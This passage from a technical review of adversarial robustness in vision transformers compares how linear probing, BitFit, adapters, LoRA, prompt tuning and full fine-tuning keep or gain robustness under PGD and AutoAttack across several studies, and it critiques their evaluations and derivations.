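Hua and colleagues report that linear probing is the most robust of their six methods on Caltech256, and call this surprising. Zhao and Bagchi find linear probing much less robust than BitFit and adapters. The table shows the robust accuracy each team reports under PGD-10 at ε = 8.

| Method | Zhao and Bagchi, Swin | Hua and colleagues, Swin | Zhao and Bagchi, ViT | Hua and colleagues, ViT |
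|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.24 | 49.13 | 46.15 | 36.68 |
| Linear probing | 53.43 | 54.47 | 46.36 | 48.22 |
| BitFit | 57.42 | 52.43 | 51.99 | 47.19 |
| Adapters | 57.78 | 52.73 | 52.60 | 46.51 |

The teams' results for linear probing differ by at most two points, but BitFit and adapters were about five to six points more robust in Zhao and Bagchi's experiments than in those of Hua and colleagues. As far as the papers describe them, the starting models and the test attack were the same, so the higher figures suggest that BitFit and adapters can do better on Caltech256 than Hua and colleagues found.

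An obvious suspect is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Hua and colleagues searched systematically. For every method and dataset they tried four learning rates and four values of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept the best of the 16 combinations on separate validation images. The ranges differed between methods:

- 0.0001 to 0.005 for full fine-tuning and BitFit
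- 0.001 to 0.05 for adapters and LoRA
- 0.01 to 0.5 for visual prompt tuning
- 0.05 to 1 for linear probing

In 12 of the 25 searches for parameter-efficient methods, the best learning rate was the highest or lowest value tried, so a better one may lie outside the range. This never happened with full fine-tuning. On Caltech256, however, the best rates for BitFit and adapters were inside their ranges, so the limits of the search are a poor explanation for the gap. LoRA's best rate on Caltech256 was the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have given a better result.

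Zhao and Bagchi started from a learning rate of 0.05 and tuned it for each experiment until the models converged. They don't list the final rates, and they acknowledge they did not optimise every setting. They mainly wanted to compare attacks used for training, so their ranking of fine-tuning methods is a by-product.

Other differences between the studies could also matter, though no experiment has isolated the cause. Zhao and Bagchi used SGD, a simple optimiser, while Hua and colleagues used AdamW, which scales the step for each parameter separately. Hua and colleagues also cropped the training images at random and held back three Caltech256 images per class, 771 in total, for validation. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the sampling error on that many images is about 1.8 points, so they could have picked a slightly worse setting by chance, but that would hardly explain a loss of five points.

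### Stronger attacks change the ranking

PGD-10 gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so both teams also ran AutoAttack on some of their models. Zhao and Bagchi ran it on Dogs and Flowers, using the same 1,000 random test images for every model. For the models trained with PGD, the table shows the drop in robust accuracy, with the PGD-10 result to the left of each arrow and the AutoAttack result to the right.

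| Method | Dogs, ε = 4 | Dogs, ε = 8 | Flowers, ε = 4 | Flowers, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 39.3 → 32.4 | 24.5 → 20.2 | 68.4 → 64.6 | 48.4 → 43.1 |
| Linear probing | 69.0 → 52.8 | 34.2 → 26.3 | 62.4 → 49.3 | 41.6 → 32.8 |
| BitFit | 66.9 → 56.9 | 37.2 → 29.8 | 69.8 → 63.4 | 49.7 → 45.6 |
| Adapters | 67.3 → 56.6 | 36.8 → 29.2 | 66.2 → 57.0 | 49.9 → 44.6 |

Linear probing loses the most in all four columns. On Dogs at ε = 4, it drops from first place to third, behind BitFit and adapters. On Flowers at ε = 4, full fine-tuning moves ahead of BitFit, but by only 1.2 points, or 12 of the 1,000 images. The order of the fine-tuning methods under AutoAttack therefore differs from the order under PGD-10. Zhao and Bagchi describe the trends under the two attacks as similar, which is true of their comparison between training attacks.

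The experiments of Hua and colleagues show the same weakness. On Dogs at ε = 8, linear probing has the highest robust accuracy of the six methods under PGD-10, at 45.45%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy falls to 30.9%, below adapters (36.3%) and BitFit (35.9%), and only full fine-tuning is lower, at 20.1%. On CIFAR-10, linear probing loses 10.7 points from PGD-10 to AutoAttack, while each of the other methods loses between 3.9 and 5.1.

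One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that pretraining used a weak attack. Linear probing keeps the features learned against that three-step attack, while every other method adjusts them, directly or through added modules, against a seven-step one.

On Caltech256, Hua and colleagues ran AutoAttack only at ε = 4, on models trained at ε = 8. Adapters had 66.7% robust accuracy, visual prompt tuning 66.3%, BitFit 65.8% and linear probing 65.7%. Linear probing no longer leads on this dataset, so their ranking is closer to Zhao and Bagchi's.

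On Dogs, the two studies have a new disagreement under the stronger attack. At ε = 4, Hua and colleagues measured 73.5% robust accuracy for linear probing, the best of their six methods, while Zhao and Bagchi measured 52.8%. Hua and colleagues again tested models trained at ε = 8, whereas Zhao and Bagchi trained separate models at ε = 4. The different training budgets may explain why full fine-tuning, BitFit and adapters are also 10 to 12 points more robust in the first study, but they don't obviously explain the gap for linear probing, which is about twice as large.

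### Best checkpoints and single runs

Robust accuracy on test images can rise and then fall during adversarial training, so researchers often keep the best intermediate version of a model, called a checkpoint. Hua and colleagues chose the checkpoint using separate validation images. Zhao and Bagchi report the peak PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, along with the natural accuracy at that checkpoint. This makes their figures somewhat too high, because a checkpoint can be the best partly by luck on those images.

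The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about half a percentage point for BitFit on Dogs at ε = 8, where p is 0.37 and n is 8,580. If these errors were independent across checkpoints, the best of 40 checkpoints would score about one point too high. The true effect is probably smaller because every checkpoint is tested on the same images. It can't explain the 12.7-point gap between BitFit and full fine-tuning on Dogs, but it could easily change whether BitFit or adapters rank higher.

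The AutoAttack sample is smaller, at 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points when accuracy is around 55%. Comparisons between methods are more precise than this because the images are the same for every model. Even so, the 0.3-point difference between BitFit and adapters on Dogs at ε = 4 amounts to only three images.

Neither team reports repeated runs with different random seeds. Each run uses a new random head, a new order of the training images and, for adapters and LoRA, new starting values in the added modules, so a second run would give somewhat different results. The published figures don't show how large the difference would be. Zhao and Bagchi also give two values for full fine-tuning on Caltech256, 50.24% in one table and 50.42% in another, probably because someone swapped two digits. The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking.

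Differences of one or two points in these studies are therefore weak evidence. The large differences, such as the failures of linear probing on CIFAR and of full fine-tuning on Dogs, are much more reliable, and both failures appear independently in the two studies.

### How a wrong gradient can make a model look robust

Much larger errors are possible if the attack follows a gradient that doesn't lead to adversarial examples. The attack then fails, and the model looks robust even though a better attack would break it. Researchers call this masked or obfuscated gradients. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in visual prompt tuning.

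Eskandar and colleagues froze a standard pretrained ViT-B and trained prompts on CIFAR-10 with conventional adversarial training. The model classified 93.21% of unaltered images correctly, and 87.62% under a PGD-10 attack that computed its gradients on the frozen network without the prompts. When they included the prompts in the gradient computation, robust accuracy fell to 1.15%.

The prompted classifier computes f(p, x), where p is the prompts and x is the image. The conventional attack follows ∇ₓf(x), the gradient of the network without prompts, instead of the correct gradient, ∇ₓf(p, x). Training also used the wrong gradient, so it tuned the prompts to counter perturbations aimed at the unprompted network.

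FGSM lowered accuracy to 78.92%, further than PGD-10 did, although ten small steps should normally find more damaging perturbations than one large step. This was an early sign that PGD-10 was overstating robustness. PGD-10 may have been weaker because it fits its perturbations closely to the wrong network, so fewer of them carry over to the right one. Attacks that don't use the model's gradients provided further evidence. Against a version with prompts in every layer and a trainable patch layer, the gradient-free attack RayS left only 5.06% accuracy, while AdaEA, which uses gradients from other pretrained models, left 66.55%.

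Eskandar and colleagues fixed the training with a method they call ADAPT. It adds two losses, one for the unaltered image and one for an adversarial example computed with the current prompts:

L = L(f(p, x), y) + λ · L(f(p, x + δ), y)

The constant λ sets the weight of the adversarial part. This version trains 820,000 parameters, about 1% of the network, and reached 79.05% natural accuracy and 38.27% robust accuracy under the corrected PGD-10. Full adversarial fine-tuning reached 82.42% and 53.41%. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell to 19.90% for ADAPT and 34.77% for full fine-tuning, so even the corrected PGD-10 made ADAPT look almost twice as robust as it was.

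The position of the prompts mattered as well as their number. Eskandar and colleagues distributed 96 prompts across the layers in different ways, always with 81,000 trained parameters. Robust accuracy under the corrected PGD-10 was 18.34% with all the prompts in the first layer and 25.17% with eight in each of the 12 layers. They argue that prompts in the first layer only change the input to a fragile network, while prompts in later layers also change how it computes its features.

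Hua and colleagues avoided this error by attacking the adapted model with all its modules. A robust Swin that they adapted to CIFAR-10 with visual prompt tuning had 57.38% accuracy under PGD-10 and 52.3% under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. The adapter and BitFit models that Zhao and Bagchi tested on Dogs and Flowers kept 79% to 92% of their PGD-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the conventionally trained prompts kept about 1% under the corrected attack.

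## How much robustness survives fine-tuning on ordinary images?

Fine-tuning a robust pretrained model on ordinary images usually destroys most of its robustness, even when training changes fewer than 1% of the parameters. Linear probing is the main exception because it doesn't change the pretrained features. Hua and colleagues measured this loss to find out how much of a fine-tuned model's robustness comes from pretraining and how much adversarial fine-tuning adds. They fine-tuned the same robust models twice with each method, once on ordinary images and once on adversarial examples, and attacked both versions with PGD-10 at ε = 8.

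The table gives their Swin-B results in percent. The "ordinary" columns show natural / robust accuracy after fine-tuning on ordinary images, and the "adversarial" columns show robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning.

| Method | Caltech256, ordinary | Caltech256, adversarial | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.89 / 0.16 | 49.13 | 98.66 / 0.92 | 59.12 |
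| Linear probing | 85.01 / 47.10 | 54.47 | 90.33 / 21.91 | 37.30 |
| BitFit | 88.49 / 0.79 | 52.43 | 98.80 / 7.06 | 56.94 |
| LoRA | 87.24 / 1.49 | 50.25 | 98.49 / 13.51 | 56.88 |
| Adapters | 87.35 / 3.90 | 52.73 | 98.68 / 4.26 | 55.70 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 86.61 / 11.50 | 53.07 | 98.39 / 14.62 | 57.38 |

On Caltech256, linear probing on ordinary images left the model with 47.10% robust accuracy, only two points less than full fine-tuning with adversarial training. Its natural accuracy was almost eight points higher (85.01% against 77.35%). However, Hua and colleagues report only PGD-10 results for models fine-tuned on ordinary images. AutoAttack might lower the 47.10% considerably, as it did for their adversarially trained linear probes on Dogs and CIFAR-10.

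Linear probing also kept the most robustness on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was only 21.91%, and its natural accuracy was eight points below that of the other methods. Adversarial training raised linear probing's robust accuracy to 37.30% and raised that of every other method from under 15% to more than 55%. In the supplement by Hua and colleagues, the results for ViT-B/16 are similar on Caltech256, where linear probing kept 32.72% and no other method kept more than 9.65%. On CIFAR-10, however, LoRA kept slightly more than linear probing with ViT-B/16 (21.58% against 19.87%).

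Hua and colleagues estimate how much robustness adversarial fine-tuning adds by subtracting the robust accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from the robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. For Swin on Caltech256, the difference is over 99% of the final robustness for full fine-tuning, 78% for visual prompt tuning and 13% for linear probing. However, adversarial fine-tuning can also preserve inherited robustness that ordinary fine-tuning would lose, and the subtraction counts this as newly added. For adapters the difference is 48.83 points, but adversarial fine-tuning of adapters in a standard pretrained Swin reached only 10.27% robust accuracy. Most of the 48.83 points therefore depend on the robust starting model.

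### Do changes in the features explain the loss?

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* introduced the idea that a network's robustness lies in its features. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues divided robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks into 17 blocks, reset the last few blocks to random values and retrained only those on ordinary images. Robustness did not fall when they retrained just the final layers, but it dropped suddenly as they retrained more of the network.

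They then trained new heads on frozen backbones. With a backbone from a robust CIFAR-100 model, a head trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images gave 72.05% natural accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8. With a standard backbone, the figures were 83.05% and 0.00%. With very few CIFAR-100 images per class, training only a head on ordinary images worked better than adversarial fine-tuning of the same robust ImageNet model. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning produced a more robust model.

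Another of their experiments tests the idea more directly. They let the whole backbone change on ordinary images but penalised changes in its features:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖z(x) − z₀(x)‖₂

Here z₀(x) is the list of features that the original robust model computes for image x, and z(x) is the list that the model being fine-tuned computes. With λ = 0.0000001, which hardly restrains the features, the CIFAR-10 model had 89.07% natural and 0.61% robust accuracy. With λ = 0.005, it had 79.35% natural and 17.61% robust accuracy. The second model is as robust as the one with the frozen backbone and seven points more accurate on unaltered images. A model can therefore keep its inherited robustness even when training changes every parameter, as long as the features stay close to the original ones.

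Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved how the movement of the features under attack limits the robustness of a linear head. Let g(x) be the features of image x, and let W_y and W_j be the head's weights for the correct class y and some other class j. The correct class leads by the margin (W_y − W_j) · g(x). A perturbation δ changes this margin by (W_y − W_j) · (g(x + δ) − g(x)), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖W_y − W_j‖₂ · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂. The prediction can't change if, for every wrong class j,

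‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ < (W_y − W_j) · g(x) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. When Nern and colleagues put a new head for CIFAR-10 on a robust CIFAR-100 model, 42.2% of the test images survived the attack, but only 13.4% met the condition.

They also measured how far an attack can move the features on average, which they call adversarial sensitivity. For a robust ImageNet model, the sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet and 15.7 on CIFAR-10, whose 32 × 32 images they had to enlarge. This may explain why linear probing, which preserves the model's features, does badly on CIFAR-10.

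Changing such features can even improve robustness. When Nern and colleagues fully fine-tuned the ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, its sensitivity fell from 15.7 to 12.6, and its robust accuracy was 38.4%, compared with 15.8% for linear probing. Full fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the robust CIFAR-100 model, raising its features' sensitivity on CIFAR-10 from only 0.98 to 8.93 and leaving 3.9% robust accuracy, compared with 42.2% for linear probing.

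The attack on the ImageNet model was probably mild, since it raised the model's loss on ImageNet itself only from 1.38 to 1.64, so the 38.4% result is not comparable with Hua and colleagues' figures at ε = 8. It is still an exception to the claim in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) that ordinary full fine-tuning cannot preserve robustness.

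Hua and colleagues think linear probing does well on Caltech256 because it doesn't distort the robust features. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training few parameters also limits how far the features can change. Training few parameters does not in itself protect the features, though, as BitFit's results on Caltech256 show. BitFit trains far fewer parameters than LoRA or adapters, but it kept 0.79% robust accuracy with Swin and 4.09% with ViT, in both cases less than adapters, which train 17 times as many parameters in ViT's backbone.

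BitFit's failure doesn't rule out distortion. A shift in every layer can add up to a large change by the end of the network, and BitFit had the highest natural accuracy of any method on Caltech256, so its features had clearly adapted to the new task. Hua and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved under each method. Distortion is a plausible explanation of their results, and the penalty experiment supports it well, but nobody has confirmed it for BitFit, LoRA or adapters.

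### Robust Linear Initialization

Fine-tuning usually starts with a random head, and this can damage good features early in training. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient that reaches the features h is

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

where W is the head's weight matrix, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. While W is random, this gradient pushes the features in arbitrary directions. It can also be large, because the predictions are still far from the labels. Training the head first reduces both problems.

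Hua and colleagues apply this to adversarial fine-tuning in a method they call Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI):

1. Attach a random head to a robust pretrained backbone, freeze the backbone and train the head on adversarial examples.
2. Keep the trained head and add any adapter or LoRA modules with their matrices at zero, so that the model still computes what it did at the end of step 1.
3. Continue adversarial training with full fine-tuning, BitFit, adapters or LoRA, usually at a lower learning rate than with a random head.

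The description of step 2 is probably incomplete. LoRA can't learn if both its matrices start at zero, and an adapter that starts at zero and uses a common activation function could learn only its output bias. Yet LoRA reached 58.62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after RoLI, compared with 37.30% for adversarial linear probing alone, so its modules must have learned something.

RoLI raised natural accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points across four fine-tuning methods and five datasets, but it requires a second round of adversarial training. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a random head, for Swin under PGD-10 at ε = 8. All columns except the last show robust accuracy.

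| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Dogs | Average | Average, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.73 | +1.76 | +6.29 | +0.48 | +20.78 | +6.21 | +7.73 |
| BitFit | +1.45 | −1.55 | +2.06 | −4.18 | +4.52 | +0.46 | +2.02 |
| LoRA | +1.74 | +0.35 | +4.25 | −2.88 | +7.52 | +2.20 | +3.71 |
| Adapters | −0.01 | −0.41 | +1.59 | −1.51 | +4.88 | +0.91 | +2.06 |

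RoLI raised natural accuracy in all 20 combinations of method and dataset but lowered robust accuracy in six, including BitFit, LoRA and adapters on CUB200. Without the Dogs dataset, the average gain in robust accuracy falls from 2.44 to 0.70 points, while the average gain in natural accuracy is still 2.3 points.

The large gain of full fine-tuning on Dogs comes almost entirely from step 1. After RoLI, the fully fine-tuned model had the same natural accuracy as adversarial linear probing alone (91.55%) and only 0.12 points more robust accuracy. The two models also had the same AutoAttack results at ε = 4 and ε = 8. The best checkpoint had evidently hardly moved from the linear probe, so RoLI helped by leaving the backbone almost unchanged. The same happened on Caltech256, where BitFit, LoRA and adapters all ended within 0.2 points of linear probing in both natural and robust accuracy.

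In other cases the second round of training improves on the linear probe. On Dogs, linear probing and full fine-tuning after RoLI both had 30.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8, while adapters, BitFit and LoRA had between 37.0% and 38.4%. RoLI raised accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 3.53 points across the four methods and five datasets, with ε = 8 for the two CIFAR datasets and ε = 4 for the others.

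Hua and colleagues also tried a head trained on ordinary images. On Caltech256, it raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning by 3.7 points, compared with 6.3 for RoLI. It also helped BitFit, LoRA and adapters, but less than a third as much as RoLI did, so most of their benefit on this dataset depends on training the head adversarially.

RoLI with full fine-tuning had the highest average robust accuracy in these experiments, at 46.25%, which Hua and colleagues call a new state of the art. Their comparison with earlier methods is uneven because TWINS-AT and AutoLoRa, which averaged 36.41% and 39.32%, used the convolutional network ResNet-50. Swin already averaged 40.04% with full adversarial fine-tuning from a random head, so part of RoLI's lead comes from the network.

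### How robustness changes during ordinary fine-tuning

Hua and colleagues measured robustness only in finished models. Li and colleagues later measured it throughout ordinary fine-tuning, starting from a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million ordinary images in 21,843 classes. Because this model had no adversarial pretraining, their results show how a standard model's resistance to very small perturbations changes as it learns a new task, but not how much robustness from adversarial pretraining survives.

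The study covers seven strategies: full fine-tuning, linear probing, BitFit, adapters, LoRA, Compacter and (IA)³. Compacter is a type of adapter that builds its matrices from smaller ones and so needs fewer parameters. (IA)³ trains factors that scale the network's intermediate values. Li and colleagues attacked the models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256, CUB200 and Dogs. They used a sixth dataset, DomainNet, to test accuracy on images in a new style, such as sketches instead of photographs. Accuracy under attack peaked during training and then fell steeply, while accuracy on new styles levelled off.

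They used PGD-15 with ε = 1, an eighth of Hua and colleagues' budget. With a much larger budget, the accuracies would probably have been too close to zero to compare. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, a new head on a standard ResNet-50 classified 90.49% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.01% under PGD-20 at ε = 5.

Li and colleagues attacked each model every 50 steps for the first 700 steps of fine-tuning and less often after that. On Caltech256, the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning, BitFit, LoRA and adapters rose to about 25% at around step 400 and then declined to about 10%. Natural accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Part of the early rise is automatic, because each model starts with a random head and gets almost every image wrong even without an attack. Li and colleagues attribute the later decline to the model learning non-robust features from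 the new dataset, which add the last few points of natural accuracy.

How robust a model is after ordinary fine-tuning therefore depends on when training stops. Robustness fell most steeply on Caltech256, CUB200 and Dogs, as natural accuracy rose through its last 10 points or so. On CIFAR-10, robustness stayed fairly stable over the last two points. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained models for future work, so it isn't known whether robust pretrained models lose robustness at a similar pace.

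To compare the strategies throughout training, Li and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's natural and robust accuracy. They kept the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, which form the Pareto frontier, and calculated the area between this frontier and the axes. A frontier made up of a single checkpoint with 90% natural and 25% robust accuracy would have an area of 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. A larger area means that training passed through better combinations of natural and robust accuracy. The table gives the areas, which they round to two decimals.

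| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

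BitFit has the largest area on both CIFAR datasets, and Compacter has the largest on the other three. Li and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty. They argue that changing the biases, as BitFit does, is enough to adapt the model to simple tasks and disturbs little of what it learned in pretraining. They argue that harder tasks need changes to the information inside the network, which Compacter makes in a compact form.

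The figures support only part of this explanation. BitFit is far ahead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trails Compacter by only 0.01 on each of the other three datasets, so it is best or nearly best on all five. Li and colleagues also describe BitFit as changing the periphery of the model, although it trains biases in every block. In the text, they report that Compacter is 57.5% above the average on Caltech256 and 24% above it on Dogs, but the areas in the table show these percentages swapped.

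Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why full fine-tuning should be less robust, based on an artificial example from Tsipras and colleagues. A linear classifier uses d weak features, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) times η, plus random noise with variance 1. Pretraining gives every feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to the weights of k features. Li and colleagues derive that 99% natural accuracy requires η ≥ 2.33/√(d + k). Under this formula, full fine-tuning (k = d) can reach the same accuracy with weaker features, which an attacker can reverse with a smaller perturbation.

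The derivation has a mistake, because it treats the noise in the original and the added terms as independent, although both multiply the same features. With the correct variance, the requirement is

η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

which gives 2.33/√d both without fine-tuning (k = 0) and with full fine-tuning (k = d). Full fine-tuning doubles every weight in this example, and that can't change which class the classifier picks. The example therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be less robust, and the case against it rests on the measurements.

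Linear probing has the smallest area on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Dogs, although it kept the most robustness in Hua and colleagues' experiments with Swin. The starting models probably account for much of this difference. Freezing the backbone preserves the features learned in pretraining, and a standard model's features are fragile. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) similarly reports that standard ImageNet models were consistently more robust after full fine-tuning than after partial fine-tuning.

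## Can the methods make a non-robust pretrained model robust?

Starting from a standard pretrained model, parameter-efficient methods usually produce a less robust classifier than full fine-tuning, and they can fail completely on a small dataset. Of the older methods, LoRA comes closest to full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and two newer methods, FullLoRA and SAFT, come closer.

Hua and colleagues applied the same adversarial fine-tuning to standard models as to robust ones. The standard models were ViT-B and Swin-B, pretrained on ordinary ImageNet images, and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. They used a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs. The table gives natural / robust accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16 under PGD-10 at ε = 8.

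| Method | CIFAR-10, from ImageNet | CIFAR-10, from CLIP | Caltech256, from ImageNet | Caltech256, from CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.91 / 50.45 | 78.53 / 45.26 | 52.82 / 25.91 | 37.16 / 5.29 |
| LoRA | 82.42 / 47.68 | 69.43 / 41.01 | 1.01 / 1.07 | 4.86 / 4.86 |
| Visual prompt tuning | 68.61 / 31.40 | 40.43 / 24.87 | 36.94 / 9.89 | 7.70 / 4.86 |
| BitFit | 56.30 / 31.19 | 55.85 / 32.06 | 41.07 / 16.07 | 8.59 / 4.95 |
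| Adapters | 64.19 / 29.13 | 58.70 / 28.51 | 46.24 / 10.94 | 7.95 / 6.60 |
| Linear probing | 52.99 / 0.21 | 74.88 / 0.00 | 53.80 / 0.50 | 26.06 / 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the ImageNet model with LoRA is only 2.8 points less robust than full fine-tuning, while BitFit and adapters are about 20 points behind. The number of trainable parameters can't explain this, because adapters train three times as many backbone parameters as LoRA. LoRA may do better because it is the only one of the five parameter-efficient methods that changes the backbone's weight matrices, but no experiment has isolated this effect. The results with Swin are similar, with full fine-tuning reaching 51.79% robust accuracy, LoRA 47.67%, and the other methods at most 35.12%.

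Robust pretraining matters much more for most parameter-efficient methods than for full fine-tuning. With ViT on CIFAR-10, starting from a robust model raised robust accuracy from 29.13% to 52.63% for adapters, but only from 50.45% to 51.62% for full fine-tuning. The true gain for full fine-tuning is probably larger, since Zhao and Bagchi reached 59.42% with full fine-tuning from a robust ViT.

The best robust accuracy of any parameter-efficient method on Caltech256 was 18.36%, for visual prompt tuning with Swin, compared with 34.77% for full fine-tuning. LoRA learned practically nothing on this dataset. Its natural accuracy was 1.01% with ViT and 0.29% with Swin, while random guessing among 257 classes would give 0.39%. With CLIP, its natural and robust accuracy were both 4.86%, as they would be if the model put every image in the same class.

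LoRA may work on CIFAR-10 and not on Caltech256 because CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images per class, compared with 57 for Caltech256. The learning rate on Caltech256 may also have been too high, since LoRA's best rate there with a robust Swin was the lowest that Hua and colleagues tried.

CLIP's much larger pretraining set did not make up for its lack of adversarial examples. After full fine-tuning, CLIP was 5 points less robust than the ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 and 21 points less robust on Caltech256. Hua and colleagues conclude that a small robust model is a better starting point than a large standard one.

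### Why a new head cannot repair fragile features

Linear probing from a standard model never reached 2% robust accuracy. The problem is in the features the head receives. Poor optimisation is an unlikely cause, since adversarial linear probing is close to a convex problem.

Suppose an attacker can change a picture of a cat, x, within the budget so that the backbone computes the same features for it as for a picture of a dog, x′. Then g(x + δ) = g(x′), and for every possible weight matrix W

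W · g(x + δ) = W · g(x′)

The head must give both images the same class, so it gets at least one of them wrong, and training can only change which one. Errors are unavoidable even when the features don't match exactly, if the attack moves the features of many images so far that no linear boundary can separate the classes.

Nern and colleagues proved a related bound on how much an attack can raise the loss:

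average of (adversarial loss − natural loss) ≤ C · L(W) · average of max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂

For softmax with cross-entropy, C is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W. Linear probing can lower only L(W), and this helps little. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in a CIFAR-10 head on a robust ImageNet model, the gap between the two losses fell only from 4.14 to 3.57. Smaller weights also don't necessarily make the predictions safer. Halving every weight and bias in the head halves an attack's effect on the scores, but it also halves the correct class's lead, so the same attacks succeed.

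The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that fragile features always lead to a fragile classifier. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves that they can, for a simplified model of data and a network with one hidden layer. In this setting, ordinary pretraining can produce features on which a head fitted to ordinary data has a much higher loss under attack. Adversarial pretraining avoids this if each hidden unit responds to only one underlying feature of the data.

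The other parameter-efficient methods can change the features, but apparently not enough to make a non-robust model robust. Hua and colleagues plotted the input gradients of their Caltech256 models as images. The gradients followed the shapes of the objects when the pretrained model was robust, but when it was a standard model, they did so only after full fine-tuning. This is a visual impression from a few examples, but it is consistent with the accuracy figures.

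### Raising the perturbation budget gradually

Some of these failures come from the training schedule. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) found that full adversarial fine-tuning of standard models often fails when it uses the final perturbation budget from the first step. With ordinary images, a Swin model starts to learn a new task in the first epoch. With ε = 4, its validation accuracy passed 5% only around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on a dataset of car models, and after epoch 30 on an aircraft dataset. Training lasted 50 epochs, so the model had little time left to learn the harder tasks, and final accuracy was lower when the delay was longer.

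Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, trains on ordinary images for the first 12 epochs, raises the perturbation budget in equal steps until epoch 37, and then keeps it there. They tested it with six standard backbones on five datasets. At ε = 8, the schedule improved natural accuracy over a fixed budget in all 30 combinations and robust accuracy in 27. They trained and tested with AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD, using ten steps for the tests.

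On Caltech256 with a fixed budget, full fine-tuning of a CLIP ViT gave 23.02% natural and 7.29% robust accuracy, a failure much like the one Hua and colleagues saw. With the schedule, which raises the budget gradually, it gave 70.68% and 33.70%. A standard ImageNet ViT reached 72.86% and 26.89% with the same schedule, so CLIP was the more robust starting point under this schedule. Its failure with a fixed budget is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its features.

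Other evidence on full fine-tuning is mixed. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks models by a combined score after five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Among the large models, a standard ViT-B and a CLIP-pretrained ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network) scored slightly higher than a robust ConvNeXt-B, but the top three medium-sized models all had robust backbones.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested only full fine-tuning and list LoRA as an open question. LoRA's results on Caltech256 look like an extreme case of the delay they describe, so a schedule might help, though not when only a head is trained on frozen, non-robust features. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) applies a similar idea to LoRA in vision-language models, starting with weak attacks and strengthening them during training.

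### FullLoRA and LNLoRA

Yuan and colleagues designed FullLoRA for standard pretrained models. They first compared two ViT-B models on CIFAR-10, one trained on ordinary images and the other on adversarial examples, by averaging the absolute values of the parameters in each block. The largest differences were in the scales and biases of the LayerNorm steps before attention and the MLP. Standard LoRA doesn't train these parameters, and Yuan and colleagues argue that its low-rank corrections can't easily make up for that.

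Their module, LNLoRA, puts a new trainable LayerNorm in front of the two LoRA matrices:

h = Wx + BA · LN(x), where LN(x) = s ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + t

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, s and t are the trainable scale and bias, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. FullLoRA uses this module in attention and the MLP, where standard LoRA is also applied, and in the layer that turns patches into vectors and the head.

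The formula can be rearranged to show what the new LayerNorm adds:

BA · LN(x) = BA · diag(s) · (x − μ)/σ + BAt

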